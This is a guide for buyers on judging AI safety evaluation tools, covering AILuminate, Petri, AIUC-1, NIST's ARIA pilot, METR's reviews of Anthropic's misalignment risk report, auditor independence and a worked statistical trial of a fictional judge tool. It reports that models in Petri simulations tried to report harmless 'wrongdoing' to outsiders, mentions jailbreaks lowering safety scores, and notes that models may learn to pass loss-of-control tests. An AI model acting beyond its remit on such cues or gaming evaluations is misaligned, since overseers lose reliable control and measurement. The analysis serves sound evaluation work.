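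- **AIUC-1** is a standard and certificate for AI agents, created by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines audits with insurance.

| Tool | Authority it cites or carries | Figures from the maker | Other people's part in it | What a buyer should still ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | The consortium's name, and a partnership with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation | 12 kinds of hazard; 24,000 English prompts, half of them hidden | Partners, including companies whose models it grades | Evidence that better grades mean fewer harmful answers in use |
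| Petri | Anthropic's name | A first trial with 14 models and 111 starting instructions | The UK institute used an early version, which is evidence of use | Evidence that its scores predict behaviour outside simulations |
| Inspect | A government institute's name | None that could validate a score, because it has no score of its own | Developers elsewhere write tests for it, which is evidence of use | Validation of each test that someone runs with it |
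| AIUC-1 | NIST's framework, the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and OWASP lists | Requirements in six areas, with regular retesting | Outside firms audit the customers, not the standard | Evidence that certified agents cause fewer failures than similar uncertified ones |

Most figures in the third column describe size. A benchmark with 24,000 prompts can sample a hazard more thoroughly than one with 200, but the number of prompts doesn't show that a judge model grades the answers properly. To check the grading, a buyer needs a comparison with human scorers, as was done for AIR-Bench.

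#### AILuminate

MLCommons hides half of AILuminate's prompts to guard against contamination, so outsiders can't inspect the prompts behind an official grade. They can examine the practice prompts, but they have to trust MLCommons to make the hidden ones similar.

Most of the grades are relative. MLCommons compares the share of a model's answers that break its rules with the share for a reference built from small, freely available models. A model is rated "Good" if its share is between half and one and a half times the reference's, and "Fair" if it is between one and a half and three times. If the reference breaks the rules in 4 per cent of answers and a company's chatbot does so in 5 per cent, the chatbot is rated "Good". If a later edition uses a reference that breaks them in only 2 per cent, the same chatbot is rated "Fair". The grade can help a buyer compare models graded in the same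 edition, but "Good" doesn't mean that a 5 per cent failure rate is acceptable for a hospital.

MLCommons itself tested one limit of the grades in 2025. When it tried jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), models' safety scores fell by about 20 percentage points on average. A buyer who expects hostile users should therefore ask for the jailbreak results too.

#### Petri

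Anthropic has a conflict of interest because it made Petri and sells models that Petri scores. In the first trial, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 roughly tied as the best-behaved models. Because Petri is openly available, anyone who suspects favouritism can rerun it with another company's model as the judge.

One of Anthropic's own findings shows why Petri scores need interpretation. When its researchers put models in invented organisations, some models tried to report wrongdoing even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. The models may have been following the cues of a familiar whistleblower story instead of weighing the harm. A score based on such conversations could reflect how a model plays a part more than what it would do in a real office. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the result, and a buyer should read it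 before treating Petri scores as a measure of character.

#### Inspect

Inspect runs whatever test somebody writes for it, so it makes little sense to ask whether Inspect itself is valid. The bank could run its insult-counting test in Inspect and get an accurate count of insults. It could then truthfully describe the test as "built on the UK government's evaluation framework," which would be borrowed authority. People can also use Promptfoo to run both good and bad tests.

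#### AIUC-1

The AIUC-1 certificate has a stronger claim to independence in one way. Outside firms audit the applicant, and insurers who rely on the certificate have to pay when a certified agent causes an insured loss. The insurers therefore have a financial reason to want strict tests, a reason that TRUSTe, the seller of privacy seals, mostly lacked.

However, an insurer loses money only on failures that lead to a claim. If an agent rejects a job applicant because of her name, she may never find out, and then the insurer pays nothing. The company that wrote the standard also benefits when more firms seek certificates. Claims data comparing certified agents with similar uncertified ones would be much better evidence than the list of frameworks the standard maps to.

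### NIST tests some applications itself

NIST has evaluated AI applications directly, which is different from a vendor citing its framework. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot of NIST's programme of the same name, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested them in three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, applications had to discuss a series without revealing the plot. They had to respect dietary needs in Meal Planner and give accurate travel advice in Pathfinder.

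Each application could face three kinds of testing. Model testing used a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to break the application's rules, and in field testing, people used it as ordinary customers might. Seven annotators then labelled 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

Searching the report for "validity" can mislead readers because NIST (2025), as in its risk framework, uses the word to mean how well the AI application meets its requirements, not the quality of the test. A participant could truthfully advertise that NIST had measured its application's validity, and a buyer might wrongly conclude that NIST had validated the measurement.

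NIST combined the results into an index from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. It published three examples and warned against comparing the columns, because each is for a different application and task.

| | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
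| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

In every column the overall score equals the highest of the three scores above it. Application C's 6.30 therefore comes entirely from model testing, and NIST's list for that scenario has eight prompts, which are requests for a Fourth of July barbecue for people such as a vegetarian, a guest with a nut allergy or someone with coeliac disease. Averaging the three scores would have given 4.16. Taking the highest makes sense for a risk such as an allergic reaction, where one bad result matters more than two good ones. But it's a choice, and a reader who saw only "6.30" wouldn't know that the people who tried the application in the field rated its risk at about 2.

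The annotators also had trouble with some conversations. In the uncalibrated results, they gave 741 answers to the question of whether an application had broken its rules. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't tell in the other 111 cases (15 per cent). A commercial tool whose judge model always returns a definite grade may hide the same uncertainty.

NIST intended the scenarios to represent more serious problems. Its instructions to red teamers describe TV spoilers as a stand-in for private, proprietary and dangerous information. This let people attack the applications without handling anything harmful. However, an application might protect its users' addresses and still reveal TV spoilers. You would need a study that tested both to conclude that an application which keeps plots secret will also protect personal data.

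NIST also matched the test questions to the quality it wanted to measure only after testing. Researchers who do this can pick questions that suit the results, even without meaning to. NIST says it can build this step into future designs, and it is working on ways to report the uncertainty in its scores. It is open about the pilot being an early attempt. The pilot examined real applications, which most cited authorities never do, but its index still needs validation.

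### METR and Anthropic's risk report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published several reviews of Anthropic's work. These reviews show how much a headline such as "independent experts agree" can leave out.

In August 2026 Anthropic issued a report on the risks from its models. In one section, it argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 20 October.

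Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

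METR's reason for agreeing matters because models' capabilities change. Someone who remembers only that METR agreed might assume that the safeguards work and will keep working. If the models were safe mostly because they couldn't do much damage, that assurance would weaken with each more capable model. A reviewer can agree with a conclusion while rejecting most of the argument for it, and a buyer should check for this in any outside review of an evaluation tool.

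Jurkovic and colleagues also described the terms of their review, which they called relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after its comments but kept all their conclusions. Readers therefore know that Anthropic could have suppressed the review's severe criticism and let it appear.

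METR's other recent work on Anthropic was done on different terms. METR (2026) summarised a pre-release check of Claude Mythos 5.1, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 check, 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one staff interview, and ten business days of access to the model | Review and edit the summary |
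| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part; no redactions made |
| Assessment of research acceleration, 5 November | A private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data | Redact non-public information; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR had the most access in November, but its readers were shown the least of the evidence that had persuaded it. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other AI developers. This may well be a good reason, and METR was free to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. But readers still can't check the redacted reasoning, so they have to rely on METR's judgement for the findings that depend on it.

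The deeper access did lead to a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

A buyer could ask any reviewer to adopt other METR practices. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) separates the public evidence it used from the non-public evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement about redactions, so a reader at least knows whether something important is missing.

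#### How independent is METR?

Some people doubt that METR is independent at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges argues could be worth millions of dollars. It has also received ten million dollars from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a funder of non-profit work on AI whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

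Gyges admits having no proof that the grant was meant for METR from the start, and a long chain of funders is weaker evidence of influence than a direct fee. The critical October review, which came out a month after this criticism, also makes it hard to believe that METR simply approves whatever Anthropic writes. But one critical review doesn't show what a reviewer with no ties to Anthropic would have written.

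Two of Gyges's other objections would remain even if METR had no ties to anyone. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR can tell the public what it found but has no power to make Anthropic change anything.

### New auditors and the rules for them

Demand for outside auditors is about to grow. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026 and have since agreed to deadlines for carrying it out. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has committed that by 31 December it will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must set minimum internal standards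 for those controls and aims to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline, so in January a company will be able to say it has an external safety auditor before the auditor has found anything. A vendor might then advertise that such an auditor uses its tool. That would be evidence that the auditor uses the tool, but the buyer would still need to ask whether the auditor had checked the tool's scores.

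Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consultancy. It wants evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models, to own none of its equity, and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

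Those conditions are reasonable, but they don't cover every commercial tie. Accenture and Anthropic announced a business partnership in December 2025, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture is probably too large to depend on one AI company, so it could meet Anthropic's test. But it also sells services built on Claude, so it presumably wants its customers to think well of Claude. Readers of its evaluation should know both facts.

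#### What an audit can conclude

Audits vary so much in depth that a buyer learns little from the word "audit" alone. Proposed AI Assurance Levels, numbered from AAL-1 to AAL-4, would make the differences explicit. The lowest level is a time-limited audit, and the highest requires continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of the most advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading few. It also calls for oversight of auditors, clear liability rules, and many more qualified people.

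Labels of this kind could help if buyers don't treat a level as a grade for the AI system. An AAL-2 audit could still find serious faults in the system. In 2024, NTIA called disclosure of an audit's scope and methods critical, especially where no agreed standard exists.

It may also be too early for some of these audits. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is not yet developed enough to justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and a model may have learned in training how to do well on the tests. Unlike accountants, who can check a company's books against agreed rules, auditors of loss-of-control risk have to help invent the rules, which makes published evidence more valuable than an auditor's approval.

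#### Who checks the auditors

Auditors' own methods need validation too. Kim and colleagues describe a process for outside reviews of AI systems that includes interview questions, a rubric and a report template. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing allocation system at a public agency, then interviewed six experts. They regard the results as early positive evidence and call for larger and longer studies. The support is modest because the team applied its own method in both trials, but a buyer can see these limits and judge the evidence accordingly.

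Financial auditors need a licence in most countries, but Kim and colleagues describe standard training and accreditation for AI auditors as still at an early stage. In September 2025 the UK government published a plan to develop the profession, starting with a code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks signatories to use qualified independent evaluators for the riskiest models, but makes an exception when a company has searched and can't find any.

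The clearest rules apply to auditors of management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check whether certifiers are competent. A buyer can look up a certifier's accreditation and its scope, but accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 covers audits of management systems, not of test scores.

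## Fifth check: testing the tool yourself and deciding how far to rely on it

Even an excellent independent reviewer may test a tool on conversations unlike the buyer's. To find out how the tool handles their own conversations, buyers need several hundred transcripts, two people who know the subject, and a spreadsheet.

This section uses the health insurer from the third check as its example. The insurer's customer chatbot is now in a trial, and a vendor has offered the insurer ChatAssay, a fictional tool that uses a judge model to read finished conversations and flag any that contain a harmful answer. In its brochure, the vendor calls ChatAssay "mapped to NIST and a leading lab's guidelines".

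### A procedure for a small team

1. Write down the decision that the score will inform. The insurer plans to have nurses review every conversation ChatAssay flags and none of the rest. A false alarm will cost a nurse a few minutes, but nobody will correct a harmful answer that the tool misses. Before seeing any results, the insurer decides that it needs a tool that catches at least 90 per cent of harmful conversations.
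2. Draw cases from real use. Nurses read a random 500 conversations and find ten harmful ones, or 2 per cent. At that rate a random 200 would contain only about four, too few to test the tool. So the team builds a separate set of 200 with extra conversations from customer complaints. It doesn't use ChatAssay's own flags to find them, because that would leave out the cases the tool misses.
3. Have two people label the 200 without seeing the tool's output or each other's labels. The nurses agree on 182, marking 31 harmful and 151 harmless. They discuss the other 18 and mark nine of those harmful, which makes 40.
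4. Run the tool. Record its version, judge model and settings, and keep every verdict. Add a few transcripts whose correct verdict is obvious, such as an exchange about opening hours.
5. Compare the verdicts with the labels, and read every transcript on which they differ.
6. Repeat the test with reworded transcripts, and again with a second judge model.

Several of these steps come from published guidance. NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, covers setting objectives and choosing a benchmark, then running the tests, and finally analysis and reporting. Comments closed on 31 March, but NIST's page still lists it as an initial public draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on NIST's draft in its guidance for outside evaluators. The UK government announced that guidance in July in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation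 best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The network says that checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample is one of the most important steps in moving from human to automated grading. It also warns evaluators not to adjust a test using the same items they report results on, so the insurer should try out ChatAssay's settings on other transcripts first. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) recommends running a pilot that compares the judge with people, and including control submissions like the obvious cases in step 4.

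The insurer wants to know how models tend to behave, but the network's guidance deals mainly with what models can do and excludes tests of how they tend to behave. Its advice on checking a judge model makes sense for both kinds of test, but an insurer that called its trial "aligned with international best practice" would itself be borrowing authority.

### What the 200 transcripts show

| | Nurses say harmful | Nurses say harmless | Total |
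|---|---|---|---|
| ChatAssay flags | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| ChatAssay doesn't flag | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Four simple percentages come straight from the table:

- Sensitivity, the share of harmful transcripts that the tool flags, is 30 ÷ 40 = 75 per cent.
- Specificity, the share of harmless transcripts that it leaves alone, is 140 ÷ 160 = 87.5 per cent.
- Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 30 ÷ 50 = 60 per cent.
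- Raw agreement is (30 + 140) ÷ 200 = 85 per cent.

An agreement of 85 per cent sounds good until you notice that a tool that never flagged anything would get 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The nurses mark 20 per cent of transcripts as harmful and the tool flags 25 per cent, so with those rates they would agree by luck on 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65 of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond luck, divided by the most there could be:

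(0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

Before their discussion, the two nurses agreed with each other at a kappa of about 0.72, so ChatAssay does noticeably worse than a second nurse would.

The sensitivity estimate comes from only 40 harmful transcripts. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 60 to 86 per cent, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. Even the upper end is below the 90 per cent the insurer asked for. The calculation assumes that the nurses' judgements are correct and that these 40 transcripts resemble the harmful conversations in ordinary use. The second assumption is doubtful because customers complain about answers that upset them, so the set probably contains too few cases where the chatbot gave bad advice politely.

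The disagreements support that suspicion. In eight of the ten missed transcripts, the chatbot politely tells a customer that a worrying symptom can wait. Most of the false alarms are conversations in which only the customer is angry.

### When harm is rare

The test set was 20 per cent harmful, but real conversations are about 2 per cent harmful. Out of 10,000 real conversations, 200 would be harmful, and ChatAssay would flag 150 of them. It would also flag 12.5 per cent of the 9,800 harmless ones, which is 1,225. Precision falls to

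150 ÷ (150 + 1,225) ≈ 11 per cent

This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in ordinary use. The specificity is uncertain, with an interval of about 81 to 92 per cent, and that alone would put the precision between 8 and 16 per cent. Kappa also drops, from 0.57 to about 0.16, even with the same error rates, so a vendor's kappa means little unless the buyer knows how common harm was in the vendor's sample.

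Whether 11 per cent is bad depends on the job. Nurses would need to read about nine flagged conversations to find a harmful one, compared with about 50 chosen at random, so ChatAssay makes them roughly five times as productive at finding faults.

ChatAssay would be a poor gate for updates, however. If an update doubled the share of harmful conversations from 2 to 4 per cent, the share that ChatAssay flags would rise only from 13.75 to 15 per cent, because false alarms make up most of the flags. On a test of 300 conversations the margin of error is nearly 4 points, so the insurer would probably miss the change and approve the worse chatbot.

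### Rewording, and a second judge

Someone on the team rewords 50 transcripts without changing their meaning, and ChatAssay changes its verdict on nine. When the team reruns the 50 originals unchanged, two verdicts change. Some of the nine changes are therefore due to randomness, which the International Network says can persist even at the setting meant to remove it. Anyone running this test should confirm that the tool received the reworded text, since Li and colleagues found that their own scoring code had ignored some edits.

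The team then gives all 200 transcripts to a judge model from another company. This second judge misses seven of the ten harmful conversations that ChatAssay missed. If the team had compared the two judges only with each other, it would have counted those seven as agreement.

Results from published comparisons between judge models and people vary widely, but some are encouraging. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a person labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and kappa between the person and the judge was 0.86 on whether a response gave usable harmful help. A simpler program that looked for set phrases missed most of the unsafe responses. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), kappa between judges and people was 0.74 for final answers, and on every measure the judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with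 each other. But that comparison used only 80 examples, and the first study had only one human labeller.

Other results are poor. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small judge model on 54 cases, and for most kinds of label it did about as well as a judge that always gave the most common answer. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three judge models scored about 280,000 responses and all agreed on roughly 22 per cent of them. Three judges choosing at random between two labels would all agree 25 per cent of the time. The researchers used the majority verdict, which always produces a label but can't make such judges trustworthy.

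The subject being judged matters at least as much as the choice of judge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judge models on two groups of questions. On violence and other obvious harms, the judges' raw agreement about safety was 92 per cent in English and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.60. On automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, raw agreement was still 74 per cent, but the corrected figure was about zero. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled most of that advice unsafe on the grounds that a model shouldn't give it at all. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting both raw and corrected agreement, because the corrected figure can look too low when nearly every answer gets the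 same label.

An insurer whose chatbot answers questions about symptoms is closer to the second group. The insurer also has its own definition of harm, which the judge may not apply. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judge models in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. The judges used explanations of unfamiliar slang well, but mostly kept applying their own definition of "unsafe" when given a different one. A buyer can check for this in an hour by telling the tool that a harmless topic, such as wine, is now forbidden, and seeing whether the tool starts to flag it.

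None of these six studies used the strongest models available in December 2026, so a current judge may well do better. That is a reason to run the trial and repeat it when the vendor changes the judge.

### Clean results and close scores

Suppose the insurer tests a new version of its chatbot on 300 conversations and finds no harmful answers. The harm rate could still be about 1 per cent, because at that rate the chance of 300 clean conversations in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. When a test finds no harmful answers, this upper limit on the harm rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of conversations.

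The calculation assumes that the 300 conversations are independent, that they are a random sample of what customers will ask, and that the insurer would have noticed every harmful answer. If the insurer relied on ChatAssay, which catches three in four harmful answers, the limit would rise to about 1.3 per cent. If the 300 were 30 conversations in ten wordings each, the limit could be as high as 10 per cent.

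Small differences between scores deserve similar caution. Say one chatbot scores 92 per cent on 300 items and a competitor scores 89 per cent on a different 300. The margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 300 + 0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 300) ≈ 4.7 points

So the true difference could be anything from about 8 points in the first chatbot's favour to 2 in the competitor's. This assumes that the items are independent and that both sets were drawn at random from the same pool. If one set were harder, the comparison would be less reliable than the margin suggests. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points, the test would need about 1,500 items per chatbot. This kind of calculation is called a power analysis.

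Giving both chatbots the same 300 items takes less testing. The insurer can ignore the items on which they do equally well. If the first chatbot wins 12 of the remaining items and loses 3, that is fairly good evidence that it is better. If it wins 24 and loses 15, the overall gap is still 3 percentage points, but luck could easily explain it.

NIST addressed the same problem in AI 800-3, its February 2026 statistical report. *New Report*, NIST's summary of that work, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the particular questions in a test) from generalised accuracy (performance on the wider pool of similar questions). A buyer nearly always wants to know generalised accuracy, since no customer will ask exactly the questions in the test. Generalised accuracy has a wider margin of error, because a different selection of questions might have given a different score. NIST evaluated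 22 models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

NIST also shows why it helps to ask each question several times. A group of models averaged about 83 per cent on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about small tables of data and one about logical fallacies. When asked the same question repeatedly, the models answered more consistently on the tables than on the fallacies, which a single run could not have shown.

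The report recommends a more advanced method, generalised linear mixed models, which can also estimate how hard each question is. This method gives narrower margins but requires more assumptions. A small team can do without this method if the team states which kind of accuracy it is reporting and how it calculated the margin.

NIST's numbering has changed. Its latest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is numbered SP 2400-801. It was released on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February. It covers how much AI helps people carry out tasks, so it doesn't replace either of the earlier documents.

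### Four ways to use a tool

| Outcome | What the first four checks must show | What your own trial must show |
|---|---|---|
| Use as a deployment gate: the score alone can stop or allow a release | The tests match the requirement, the evidence covers this use, and people independent of the vendor produced some of it | The whole interval for each important error rate is on the right side of a limit you set beforehand, and rewording rarely changes a verdict |
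| Use as one input among several | The tests match part of the requirement, and the vendor's study is open enough to check | You know the error rates, and some other check covers what the tool misses |
| Use only to find faults | Some tests concern faults you care about; no validation study is necessary | People confirm enough of the flags to repay the time spent reading them |
| Do not use | The tests don't match your need, or the vendor won't let you see them | The tool does no better than a constant answer or random reading |

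The third outcome requires so little evidence because a person can read each flagged conversation and see whether it contains a fault. This holds only if nobody treats an absence of flags as evidence that there are no faults.

Higher stakes mainly mean that a buyer can accept fewer misses. A retailer looking for rude replies might settle for a sensitivity of 75 per cent. If a missed conversation could mean an untreated heart attack, the insurer may want 99 per cent, and to show that, the tool would have to catch about 300 harmful transcripts without a miss. Catching 40 out of 40 would support a claim of only about 93 per cent. For such uses the buyer should also insist on independent evidence and repeat the trial after every change of judge model.

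*Measurement Without Validity* proposes minimum levels of chance-corrected agreement: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 where a score decides deployment or compliance. It recommends a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, for many designs, but in the insurer's trial that also comes to 0.57, below all three levels. The levels are useful as warnings, but they can't settle how far to rely on a tool, because the same tool gets a different figure when harm is rarer, and a single figure counts a false alarm and a missed emergency as equally bad. Buyers will often have to calculate chance-corrected agreement themselves. Of the 55 studies of AI agents in the paper's survey, which the author hand-picked, 26 didn't report it.

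### ChatAssay through the five checks

The insurer asks what the brochure's claim means. The vendor sends a table linking its tests to version 1.0 of the NIST framework and to an AI company's usage policy. The vendor has no saved copy of the policy and can't say which version it used. Neither NIST nor the AI company has examined ChatAssay, so the claim is only about where the test categories came from.

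The table links ChatAssay to Measure 2.6, which covers safety. ChatAssay's tests check for abuse, encouragement of self-harm and instructions for making weapons. None checks for advice to delay medical care, so the tests cover only part of what the insurer needs.

In the vendor's validation report, ChatAssay agreed with human labels on 94 per cent of 1,000 general conversations in English. The appendix shows that 50 of the 1,000 were harmful, so a tool that never flagged anything would have agreed with the labels on 95 per cent.

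The vendor's staff did the study. The vendor later paid a consultancy to review it, but the consultancy only read the report and didn't rerun anything.

In the local trial, ChatAssay's sensitivity is well below the insurer's minimum, and it has a gap where mistakes would be most dangerous. The insurer therefore can't use it as a gate. ChatAssay could serve as one input if something else reliably caught bad advice about symptoms, but the insurer has nothing like that yet. Regardless of the two names in the brochure, the insurer decides to use ChatAssay only to find faults. Nurses read the flagged conversations and a random sample of the unflagged ones, instead of leaving all the unflagged ones unread as the insurer had planned.

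### Questions for the vendor

| Question | An answer that should worry you |
|---|---|
| What can I conclude from a pass? | "That your AI is safe." |
| Which version of each cited document did you use, and what did you leave out? | "We cover the whole framework." |
| How many harmful cases did people find in your validation sample, and how many did the tool miss? | "It's 95 per cent accurate." |
| May I see 50 items that I choose at random, with the raw answers and scores? | "That's proprietary," with no offer of a confidential viewing |
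| If I change the definition of harm, do the verdicts change? | "Just paste your policy into the box." |
| Which judge model do you use, and when did you last change it? | "Always the newest one," with no comparison of old and new scores |
| Who besides you has tested it, and could you have stopped them publishing? | A list of customers |
| Which languages and kinds of conversation did you validate it on? | "It works in over 50 languages." |
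| What is it bad at? | "Nothing our customers have noticed." |

A vendor that keeps its test items secret can show a sample under a confidentiality agreement. It can also release scores for individual items without their text, which allows some of the analysis that *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calls for. A small company may not have done a study yet. If it admits this and offers to help the buyer test the tool, that is one of the better answers a buyer can get.

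### When the evidence is missing but a decision is due

If the contract with the old call centre ends in two weeks and nobody has time to label 200 transcripts, the insurer can limit how it uses the chatbot. The chatbot could answer questions about bills and opening hours and pass anything about symptoms to a person, or it could serve 5 per cent of customers for a month. Either way, a mistake affects fewer people and the insurer can reverse its decision.

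Even a day of reading transcripts helps. If 2 per cent of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 100 will include at least one harmful conversation about 87 per cent of the time, and an alert nurse may spot a pattern that no vendor's test covers. A team with no transcripts can look for public test items that resemble its own use case. The search tool from Diddee and colleagues takes about five seconds, but for specific everyday tasks only around 56 per cent of its top 20 results were relevant, so someone has to check them.

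Delaying the chatbot can also harm customers. If they now spend an hour on hold, or tired staff give them wrong answers, the insurer should compare the chatbot with that service. It should estimate both error rates, however roughly, before it treats delay as the safe choice. Where a mistake could kill someone and nobody would catch it in time, missing evidence is enough reason to keep a person in charge of the answer.

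Whoever decides how far to rely on the tool should write a page that lists what the insurer doesn't know, who accepted the risk, what result would make the insurer stop using the tool, and when it will review the decision. The page can include "Mapped to NIST" as a description of the product, but not as evidence that the tool is valid.
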